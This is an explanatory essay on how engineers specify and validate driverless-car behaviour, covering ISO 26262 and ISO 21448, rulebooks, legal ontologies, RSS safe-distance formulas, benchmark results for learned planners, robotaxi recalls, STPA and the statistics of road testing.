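| Test | Send a vehicle towards the robotaxi from just inside and just outside the stated distance |

Each row involves a decision that the row above left open, which is why Bergenhem and colleagues want more refinement steps and want ISO 26262 amended to prescribe them. If engineers went straight from "drive safely" to a detection range in metres, a reviewer could not tell whether the range was right or what else the goal required. With smaller steps, the reviewer can compare each level with the next. But extra steps cannot restore something that was missing at the top. If nobody thought of the van's driver walking back into the road, every level could match the one above and still leave the driver out.

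### Why the usual hazard analysis fits badly

ISO 26262 has its own procedure for finding safety goals. Engineers list the harmful ways a function could malfunction and combine each with the driving situations in which it might cause an accident. They rate each combination by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the people involved could avoid the accident. The ratings determine how rigorous the safety work has to be.

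Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that this procedure does not suit a system that makes its own tactical decisions, for two reasons. The list of situations would be practically endless unless the operational design domain was very small, and the vehicle influences which situations it gets into. For example, a robotaxi that always pulls into the oncoming lane to pass double-parked vans may meet buses there every day, while one that always waits behind the vans never will. Statistics on how often human drivers meet buses this way are therefore a poor guide to how often either robotaxi will.

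The procedure also treats a loss of performance as a hazard in itself. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is dangerous with a human driver, who expects stronger braking. An automated system that knows about the fault can slow down and keep a longer distance. Even with fully working brakes, a system designed to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable would seldom need much more than 4 m/s². The need for hard braking therefore depends partly on the design, and engineers who use it as an input to the analysis risk circular reasoning.

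Finally, the procedure uses the same frequencies everywhere, although snow is seasonal and pedestrians cross some streets far more than others. This could make the vehicle needlessly cautious in most places.

Warg and colleagues instead propose starting with limits on how often bad outcomes may occur. Developers divide outcomes into classes, from deaths down to making another driver brake hard, and set a limit for each class. They then sort all conceivable incidents into types. For example, hitting a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h might be one type and hitting one at a higher speed another. For each class of outcome, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the limit. Each incident type becomes a safety goal, and the list of goals is complete by definition because every incident belongs to some type.

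This completeness is an advantage, but it applies only to outcomes. The budget may limit how often a robotaxi makes an oncoming driver brake hard, but it does not specify what the robotaxi should do behind the van. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers must still analyse scenarios when they design a way to meet the goals. They also leave open what frequencies society should accept.

They are sceptical of using rules such as "do not exceed the speed limit" as safety goals, because it is hard to show that a set of such rules is complete or that following it makes driving safe. Developers still need lower-level rules, though, because a vehicle's planning software cannot choose a path from an annual limit on injuries alone.

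### Ranking the rules

The van brings several reasonable rules into conflict. The robotaxi should stay on its side of the line, keep its distance from the van and from oncoming traffic, and not block the street. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues handle such conflicts with a ranked set of rules called a rulebook, which they developed for the cars of nuTonomy, then part of the supplier Aptiv. According to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the rules can come from traffic law, local culture or what customers expect.

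Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a score to a possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. The score for a 45 km/h speed limit could be the time the car spends above 45, multiplied by how far it exceeds the limit. A yes-or-no rule would treat one second at 46 km/h the same as ten minutes at 90. With a graded score, a car that has to break the rule for a more important reason breaks it as little as possible.

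One of Censi and colleagues' examples closely resembles the van. A car has four ways to deal with an obstacle in its lane:

| Option | Remains blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Gets too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes | Short |
| Go around it | No | Yes | No | Longer |
| Go around it with more room | No | Yes | No | Longest |

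The rulebook ranks avoiding blockage highest and path length lowest, and at first leaves lane keeping and clearance unranked against each other. This makes stopping the worst option and the shorter way around better than the longer one, but it doesn't settle whether the car should squeeze past or go around. The car squeezes past if the developer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses the lane boundary if the developer ranks them the other way.

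For the van, a developer might want this order, starting with the most important rule:

1. Do not hit anyone or anything.
2. Keep a safe distance from oncoming traffic.
3. Leave at least 1 metre beside the van, in case someone opens a door.
4. Do not remain blocked.
5. Do not cross the solid line.
6. Keep the path short.

The robotaxi would go around the van when the other lane was clear and wait when a bus was coming. It would not squeeze past, even if that was the only way to get moving. If rules 4 and 5 were swapped, it would wait until the van left, even if the other lane was empty.

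A strict ranking like this gives each rule absolute priority over the rules below it. If the widest available path leaves 99 centimetres beside the van, the robotaxi waits, even if waiting blocks the street for an hour. Developers can lower the threshold or vary it with speed, but their choice of threshold then matters as much as the ranking.

Rankings can also contain contentious value judgements. In another example, a car will hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ranking limits the company's liability, but it would not always minimise injuries. Censi and colleagues would like nationwide regulations, based on public discussion, to set these priorities.

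Developers can extend a rulebook in three ways without reversing any of its existing preferences: by ranking two previously unranked rules, by merging two rules of equal rank, or by adding a rule at the bottom. This lets a company adapt a national rulebook to one city. These methods help less when someone discovers a missing safety rule that belongs near the top, such as one about fire hoses. Adding it there could change what the car does in situations that engineers have already tested.

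Salem and colleagues object that Censi and colleagues do not explain how to choose a rulebook for each situation. The order above works for an abandoned van but would be wrong if the van were the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. Later researchers responded with rulebooks that change with the situation. Salem and colleagues reply that the choice of ranking still depends on assumptions, which developers need to document during design.

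### Recording the facts behind a rule

Salem and colleagues' own method is meant to make those assumptions visible. It uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them. They demonstrate the method on two scenarios under German law, one of which involves a pedestrian about to use a marked crossing.

Developers begin with sources such as the traffic code, court rulings and legal commentaries, and work out which facts must be true for a legal duty to apply. For example, the car must stop if there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian intends to use it. The law does not define this intention, so developers have to decide what counts as a sign of it, and they record that decision.

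They then model the road, the road users and the possible manoeuvres in two linked ontologies. A grid of twelve zones, including the one the car is in, gives the position of everything nearby. Rules connect facts to manoeuvres, and each manoeuvre links to its legal source.

For the van, the facts might be that a vehicle occupies the zone ahead, that it is an obstruction rather than part of a queue, and that the oncoming lane is free. If all three hold, a rule allows the driverless vehicle to pass. "Obstruction" is a legal term and, like the pedestrian's intention, needs interpreting. The developers might decide that a van counts as an obstruction after standing still for ten seconds with its hazard lights on. If a court later disagrees, the developers can trace every requirement that depends on this decision.

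A program called a reasoner draws conclusions from the facts and rules and checks them for contradictions. For example, it could find that one rule allows the robotaxi to pass while another prohibits it from crossing any solid line. Experts still have to judge whether the behaviour is right, because rules can be consistent but wrong. A specification requiring the car to overtake every queue at a red light could pass the check.

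The reasoner also cannot prove that the specification is complete. It treats anything the developers have not modelled as unknown, not as false. If they had not modelled a cyclist behind the van, the reasoner would not infer that there was no cyclist, but it would not produce a requirement about one either.

Other researchers have translated parts of the German traffic code directly into formal logic. Salem and colleagues criticise this because legislators often use vague language on purpose, so that the law can adapt to new cases. A formula fixes one interpretation and hides the assumptions behind it, and German legal scholars do not generally accept formalising law. This objection also applies to some extent to Salem and colleagues' own rules. They respond that they do not claim to guarantee legal compliance, only to record the assumptions so that people can challenge them if the car misbehaves.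 This is a fair reply, but two scenarios are not enough to show that developers could keep such records for a whole city.

### Calculating a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides formulas for distances that neither a ranking nor an ontology determines, such as how far away an oncoming car has to be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They based it on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

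The model formalises five common-sense rules. A car should not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and should not assume that others will give it the right of way. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a mathematical proof of safety because they thought road testing could not provide enough evidence. Showing that automated cars cause no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a company would have to repeat that driving after any change to the planning software. No company can guarantee that its car will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another from swerving into it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes a crash.

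*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, describes each rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can check the condition from current speeds and positions, without predicting the future. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

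Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating at 3 m/s². It covers 10.4 metres in that time and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, so the minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 38.5 metres and the minimum distance falls to about 24 metres.

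When the gap becomes too short, the proper response is to start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car doing this never hits the one in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* reports a proof of the car-following rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

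Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found cases that the formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars would stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it could hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover these cases.

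### What the proof assumes

The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake, so the safe gap depends on an assumed maximum. The 24-metre gap assumes 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 5 metres less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h, even though the mathematics is correct.

A more cautious value increases the gap. In the extreme case, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and needs 49 metres instead of 24. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and want regulators to set reasonable values. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists different values, taken from the UN's lane-keeping regulation: a response time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the following car and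 7 m/s² for the car ahead. With these values and the same acceleration as before, the RSS formula gives about 29 metres.

Koopman and colleagues list events that could break the assumptions, such as a boulder stopping the car in front, sudden ice or overheated brakes. They also calculate the following distance for two cars at 25 m/s under different ranges of braking. The results range from 1.4 to 727 metres, with the largest for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. People would not accept a gap of half a kilometre on a dry summer day, so Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions, each with its own distance. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the distance to the reported road surface and adds a margin when visibility is poor. Both methods shorten the gap in good conditions, but the vehicle must recognise the conditions correctly.

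The standard IEEE 2846-2022 sets out the minimum that developers must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in certain scenarios. Salem and colleagues note that it leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values. IEEE 2846-2022 excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee safety, so a car could follow it and still hit a cyclist that its sensors missed.

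A provably safe gap can also surprise people. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula to the two-second rule that human drivers use, which would give 40 metres at 20 m/s. A gap of 43 metres is close to this, but in dense traffic other drivers may see it as room to cut in. Each time they do, the robotaxi has to brake to restore the distance, and the driver behind may not understand why. A gap of 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds, could be just as safe by the formula and still feel like tailgating to the passengers and the driver in front. Koopman and colleagues warn that overly conservative values could make a car safe but annoyingly timid.

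*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises another objection, that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from the proper response and this turns out to help someone. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* answers the related criticism that RSS only protects cars from blame, maintaining that good judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame for them. The fifth rule supports this by requiring a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing, but it does not resolve how to assign responsibility afterwards.

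Mobileye has also applied RSS to 37 types of situation that, according to 2004 data, precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in the United States. This suggests that the rules cover most kinds of crash between human drivers. It doesn't show how well the rules work in situations that don't end in a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

### The finished requirement for the van

RSS has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other, which adds the distances both need to stop. Suppose the robotaxi passes the van at 5 m/s while an oncoming car approaches at 15 m/s. Both may accelerate at 3 m/s² while responding, after which the robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds for both cars, the safe distance is 48 metres. Raising the response time to one second, which a human driver in the oncoming car could well need, increases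 the distance to 69 metres.

The robotaxi has to keep this distance until it is back in its own lane. If it drives 30 metres in the oncoming lane over 6 seconds, the oncoming car travels 90 metres in that time. The gap at the start must therefore be at least 30 + 90 + 69 metres, or about 190 metres.

The developer can now write that the robotaxi may cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if:

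- the vehicle has stood in the lane for at least 10 seconds with its hazard lights on, and is not part of a queue;
- the robotaxi can see at least 190 metres of the oncoming lane, and no vehicle is approaching within that distance;
- there is room to return to the lane beyond the stationary vehicle; and
- it can pass at 5 m/s with at least 1 metre of clearance.

Otherwise it waits. The figures are illustrative, but a tester could check every condition except perhaps the one about the queue, which needs its own definition.

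The requirement is still incomplete. It does not cover the van pulling away while the robotaxi is beside it, or a second van parked 20 metres further on. If an oncoming driver was speeding at 20 m/s, they would be only 40 metres away when the robotaxi got back into its lane, whereas the formula requires 99. An oncoming driver might also stop and wave the robotaxi through. A human would go, but this robotaxi would stay where it is because a vehicle is within 190 metres. If another robotaxi was waiting behind a van on the other side, each could wait for the other indefinitely. On a busy street, the 190-metre gap may never come, and the requirement sets no limit on the wait.

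### Whether software follows the rules

A written requirement does not ensure that the software obeys it, particularly if the planner, the part that chooses the path, learned to drive from examples. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 planners in a simulator with road layouts from Moscow, using 5,800 scenes that covered 34 traffic signs. To pass a scene, a planner had to obey the sign and reach its destination.

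The eight standard planners passed only 2.9% to 9.0% of the time. The low scores are not surprising, because the planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules and the researchers deliberately made the prohibited road the shortest route in some scenes. But a planner can seem competent without following signs. The one with the lowest pass rate, 2.9%, reached its destination in 73.7% of scenes, the best rate among the eight.

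The researchers then trained one planner on examples of compliant driving, and its pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Most of its remaining failures were scenes where it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. When they hid which sign was which in a sample of scenes, its pass rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the planner was using the signs.

The test gave the planners the sign information directly, so it did not measure how well a car recognises signs. It also mostly targeted one rule at a time, whereas the van requires a planner to weigh several.

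In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models on conflicting traffic rules. The models, which process both images and text, answered multiple-choice questions based on rules from five countries. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% of questions about a single rule correctly, but only 44.2% when one rule required an action and another prohibited it. Guessing would yield 25%. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of the questions.

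Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the best score on conflicts only to 47.4%, so misreading the images was not the main problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test also supplied a fixed principle for deciding which rule takes priority, but a robotaxi developer has to set those priorities, for example by deciding whether a blocked street justifies crossing a solid line.

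## Why decisions are hard to predict, and how to search for missing situations

Engineers can write requirements for situations they have thought of, such as a double-parked van. A driverless vehicle also encounters situations that nobody on the team thought of, and its software still has to decide what to do in each one.

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop, and it did, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later.

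Officers, crossing traffic and large obstructions would all appear on any list of things a city car has to deal with. The difficulty in this scene came from their combination, which raised the question of how long an officer's instruction lasts once the officer is out of sight. Few people would think to ask this beforehand. Most human drivers would assume that the instruction lasts until the officer waves them on. The public accounts do not establish whether Waymo lacked a requirement about this or had one that the software failed to meet.

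### Open contexts

Public roads are an open context, so no specification can describe them completely. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, point out that people can usually say what a car should do in a specific setting but cannot list all the settings that matter. Written expectations therefore stay abstract, and two engineers may interpret the same sentence differently.

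Which settings matter also depends on the vehicle. Metal structures beside the road can affect a car with radar, while heat radiation matters only if the car has a sensor that heat can disturb. Replacing one kind of sensor with another therefore changes which situations engineers need to consider, even on the same streets.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses "edge case" for anything under-represented in the data the software learned from, however common it is on the street. Some edge cases are novel objects or conditions, but others are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian might rest a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good set of training data includes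 people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include enough examples of them in these combinations.

### What engineers can be uncertain about

Burton and McDermid sort the resulting uncertainty by what it affects. Specification uncertainty concerns whether the definition of safe behaviour is complete and appropriate, such as whether it covers an officer who disappears from view. Technical uncertainty concerns how the components perform. A camera may miss the officer in low sun, or the software may react differently to two scenes that look the same. Assurance uncertainty concerns the argument that the vehicle is safe. A developer who stages 500 encounters with officers on a test track may not know how well the results predict the vehicle's behaviour in the next real encounter.

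More data reduces some of this uncertainty. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) separate randomness from lack of knowledge in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW and its partners assessed the company's first Level 3 system. Whether a pedestrian steps into the lane is random, and collecting data will not make it happen less often. If engineers don't know how often a sensor misses pedestrians, they lack knowledge, and they can reduce that uncertainty by measuring.

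Neither description fits a situation that is missing entirely from the engineers' model. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty, and its results are often called unknown unknowns. Engineers cannot assign a probability to something they have not thought of. The vehicle's own checks rely on the same incomplete model, so someone or something outside the system has to reveal the omission.

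Many monitoring programs try to detect unusual situations by looking for sensor data that differ from normal data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* argues that such programs are ill-suited to unknown unknowns, because a system's behavior can change while the data still look normal. This may have happened at the intersection in May, since a clear intersection that an officer has closed can look much like any other clear intersection.

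Tests can have the same blind spot as the software. If engineers design both on the assumption that an officer directing traffic stays visible, the car will pass, and the result will seem to confirm that it obeys officers. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence, because a team that lacks evidence at least knows it has more work to do.

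### From a flickering label to a decision

In Burton and colleagues' example, the software rates an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next. Whether this perception error affects the driving depends on the rest of the software. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) traces how such errors spread. If glare makes the camera software miss the vehicle ahead for one frame, the tracking software will very likely fill in the missing position, because it keeps a record of where objects were a moment ago. If nothing corrects the error, the car may fail to brake. Even then, a crash requires a dangerous situation, such as driving close behind another vehicle at motorway speed.

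Tracking can also make a short error longer. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and its camera takes ten frames per second. To avoid braking for objects that aren't there, its tracker drops an object after three poor frames and accepts a new one only after five good frames. If a pedestrian's rating falls for three frames, the planner doesn't receive the pedestrian again until half a second after the rating recovers. The car covers 7.5 metres in that time. Each threshold may have been a sensible choice on its own.

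The same amount of error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how noise in the sensor data changes the decisions of driving models that process images and language. A single limit on noise was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. Average error also predicted risk poorly, because two kinds of noise can shift the planned path by the same amount on average while one causes severe changes more often. For example, an average shift of 10 centimetres might come from a constant slight wobble or from an occasional swerve into the next lane.

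A driverless car can detect a hazard and still make the wrong decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi encountered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on faster roads the company's cars might slow down after detecting standing water but fail to stop. A better water detector would not have fixed this fault, which affected all 3,791 vehicles in the recall.

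The planner also depends on predictions about other road users, who react to what the car does. Suppose a robotaxi needs to merge into a line of cars. If its software predicts that a driver will make room once the robotaxi starts to move over, the robotaxi will merge more aggressively. If the software predicts the driver's path without considering the robotaxi's own plan, the robotaxi will tend to wait. Ullrich and colleagues report this pattern from earlier research and describe efforts to let prediction and planning influence each other, so that the car is neither aggressive nor too passive.

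This makes the software harder to check one part at a time. The planner may choose to merge because the prediction software forecasts that the other driver will yield, while that forecast assumes the robotaxi will merge. This reasoning is circular, yet every value passed between the planner and the prediction software can be within its permitted range. The real driver may see the robotaxi edging over, mistake this for hesitation and close the gap. An engineer who replays a recording of that driver will not see this reaction, because a recorded driver does the same thing whatever the robotaxi does.

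### The paradox of learned driving

Engineers who train a vehicle on examples of good driving don't have to write a rule for an officer who disappears behind a bus. They still face the specification problem, because it is now difficult to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect.

The demonstration requires much of the work that training was supposed to avoid. Before a tester can grade what the car does when the officer disappears, someone has to decide what it should do. The tester also has to think of trying that case. If the rule were handwritten, a reviewer might find the line that cancels an instruction when the officer is no longer visible. A trained network has no such line, and how it reaches a decision is hard to decipher, so the tester has to infer the rule from how the car behaves in tests.

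Correcting a learned fault can be difficult too. Some developers use end-to-end models, which learn to turn sensor data directly into driving actions. Koopman speculates that these models make sophisticated driving easier to achieve but faults harder to remove, because engineers have to guess which new examples will change the behaviour. Waymo's trouble with school buses may be an example. The company released a software update in late 2025 to stop its cars passing stopped school buses, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The report does not establish that learning was the cause, and updates can fail for many reasons.

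### Learned driving in unfamiliar situations

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested how well seven learned driving models handle unfamiliar situations in the simulator CARLA. It used 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contained a standard CARLA situation, and the other had the same location and traffic but one unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Because the routes differ only in that change, the difference in results measures its effect and not, for example, the difficulty of the junction.

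All seven models did worse on the changed routes, with success rates falling by 22.8% on average relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, which can also describe its driving in words, dropped from 79.3% to 55.0%. The researchers then used a score that combines success rate with driving quality to look more closely at the four models that had driven reliably on the familiar routes.

| What the researchers changed | Example | Average fall in combined score |
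|---|---|---|
| The behaviour required | Stopping because vehicles block the whole road | 53.6% |
| Something to steer around | An unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | 33.6% |
| Something to slow down or stop for | A deer instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Something irrelevant | A construction cone in another lane | Small |

The models therefore slowed fairly well for unfamiliar things but were poor at actions they had rarely been shown. When uncertain, they usually continued along the lane instead of stopping. On one blocked road, a model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed.

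Poor perception cannot explain all of the failures. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it does not have to recognise anything. It scored 100 in a construction scene, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it encountered a certain arrangement of cones, without learning that a car cannot drive through an obstacle. In another scene, a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane. SimLingo hit them in 87% of attempts, and its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there.

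A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so the routes could be completed. But the researchers had extended the program to handle these situations, so its success is not evidence that handwritten rules cope better with surprises.

The percentages do not apply to commercial robotaxis, because CARLA is only partly realistic and the seven models are research systems without the data or safeguards of a commercial fleet. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator. The experiment does show that a model can drive well in familiar situations for reasons that have little to do with why a person would drive that way, and that an ordinary test that resembles the training data will not reveal this.

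### Known and unknown triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives developers a procedure for finding such weaknesses. Unlike ISO 26262, it requires them to search for insufficiencies in the specification as well as in the system's performance. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes, which engineers consider under ISO 26262 only if a requirement already covers them.

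Engineers search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a functional insufficiency. Smoke is one example. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that in July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke. A triggering condition is known once engineers have connected it to an insufficiency, and they can then improve the system or keep it away from the condition. The standard requires an argument that the conditions still unknown are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

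Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the steps:

1. Specify and design the system.
2. Identify hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, and decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures.
3. Search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.
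4. If the risk is too high, change the system or restrict its use, then return to the first step.
5. Plan the tests and evaluate the known hazardous scenarios.
6. Look for unknown ones, for example through long drives on public roads.
7. Argue that the residual risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring it once the vehicle is in service.

Returning to the first step is important because a fix can create a new problem. For example, a car that stays put whenever an officer disappears might wait forever after the officer has gone home.

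Burton and McDermid object that the standard offers no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the triggering conditions that remain. They also expect some to remain in any complex system, because many depend on interactions between the surroundings and the system's internal state that are very hard to predict. They therefore want vehicles that can absorb unforeseen events as well as withstand foreseen ones. Werling and colleagues complain that, for Level 3 and above, the standard suggests dividing the whole vehicle's risk limit into performance targets for its components but is vague about how.

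### Analysing the vehicle as a control system

Engineers need a way to identify triggering conditions. Traditional methods start from faults. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers consider what would happen if each component failed, while in fault tree analysis they work backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. Burton and McDermid consider these methods insufficient for automated driving, where an accident can result from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

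Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, instead look for ways that control of a system could become inadequate. They might analyze the intersection with the police officer as follows.

The team first names the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the robotaxi enters an intersection that an officer has closed to it. The team then draws a diagram showing each controller, what it controls, and the feedback it receives. In this example, the officer directs the robotaxi, the planner controls the brakes, and cameras provide feedback on what the officer is doing.

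Next, the team examines each command for ways it could be unsafe. The robotaxi might fail to hold its brakes when the officer tells it to stop, or hold them when the officer wants it to clear the intersection. It might apply them too late or release them too soon. The team then looks for causes of each possibility. For example, the robotaxi could release the brakes too soon because its software treats the instruction as over when the officer disappears. The team therefore requires the vehicle to remain stopped until an officer releases it, and must then decide what should happen if the officer leaves.

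This analysis can find the problem even if no component fails, and the team can do it before anyone writes software. But the example benefits from hindsight. A team that left traffic officers out of its diagram would not ask when their instructions expire. A team may also miss situations because it lacks local knowledge. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how California police slow a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car across the lanes, and how a Waymo tried to drive past one of these rolling roadblocks. Hogan had not heard of the practice before moving to California, and engineers from elsewhere might not have either. STPA also does not estimate how often a problem will arise.

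### Generating and simulating scenarios

A more mechanical approach is to combine conditions systematically. Engineers describe a scenario first in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car", then as ranges of speeds, distances and light levels, and finally as exact values that a simulator can run. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines descriptions of the road and its surroundings with 21 driving behaviours. Each combination produces a family of scenarios with pass/fail criteria. The same scheme could label recordings from a fleet, although the paper leaves this to future work. A developer might then find combinations that the fleet had never recorded, such as a car obeying an officer at night in the rain.

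The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten conditions with five possible values each give about 9.8 million scenarios. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would need almost 19 years to run them, and three more conditions would multiply that time by 125. In most of these scenarios, nothing dangerous would happen. Many of the 86 papers in Zhang and colleagues' review therefore propose ways to find critical scenarios, which are those with a potential for harm that engineers need to examine.

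AI can also propose the scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates layouts with features such as hidden areas, clutter and narrow passages, then runs them in the Unity 3D simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the system flags the layout as a previously unknown, unsafe scenario. It stores the layout with the measurements so engineers can trace the failure and use the results in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

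Such a search can find combinations that people would overlook, and engineers can repeat each one exactly after a fix. But it can vary only what its designers have included, so if the generator has no police officers, it will not test a situation in which a bus hides one from view. It also detects only the failures that someone has defined. If the limits concern only speed and distance, the search will not flag a robotaxi that parks slowly on a fire hose.

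The simulator adds its own errors, because its rain may affect the cameras differently from real rain and its pedestrians may behave too predictably. Poddey and colleagues propose writing down the assumptions behind such tests and monitoring them separately after release. For example, a developer could record every time a real officer disappears from view while their instruction is still in force.

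### What miles without a crash can prove

Road tests put the whole vehicle, including its sensors, in real weather and among real people, so they can reveal things that nobody put into a model. Their weakness is that they require so much driving. The calculation below is illustrative, but developers use the same mathematics.

Suppose harmful events happen at a constant average rate of r per mile, independently of one another. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). If the rate were high, a long drive without an event would be unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no event falls to 5%:

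e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After one million miles without a harmful event, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about three per million miles. The true rate could be far lower, but a test of that length cannot show it. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one death per 100 million miles.

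Betschinske and colleagues derive the same formula from the example in ISO 21448 and explain that the vehicle fails if a harmful event occurs before the test ends. The developer may not then add more miles, because repeatedly extending tests would let too many unsafe vehicles pass. A developer could plan from the start to allow one event, but the required distance would rise to about 4.7 divided by the target rate, or about 470 million miles in this example.

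The formula also assumes a constant rate, but a software update can change the rate. Strictly, the count starts again with each version unless the developer can show that it is no more dangerous than the last. The test routes must also resemble the roads the vehicle will use, so a million miles on wide, sunny streets are little evidence of how it will drive in snow. Events must be independent too, which is doubtful when thousands of cars run the same software. Engadget mentions a malfunction in Wuhan that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Counting these as 100 separate failures would be misleading, but so would treating the malfunction as no worse than one stopped car.

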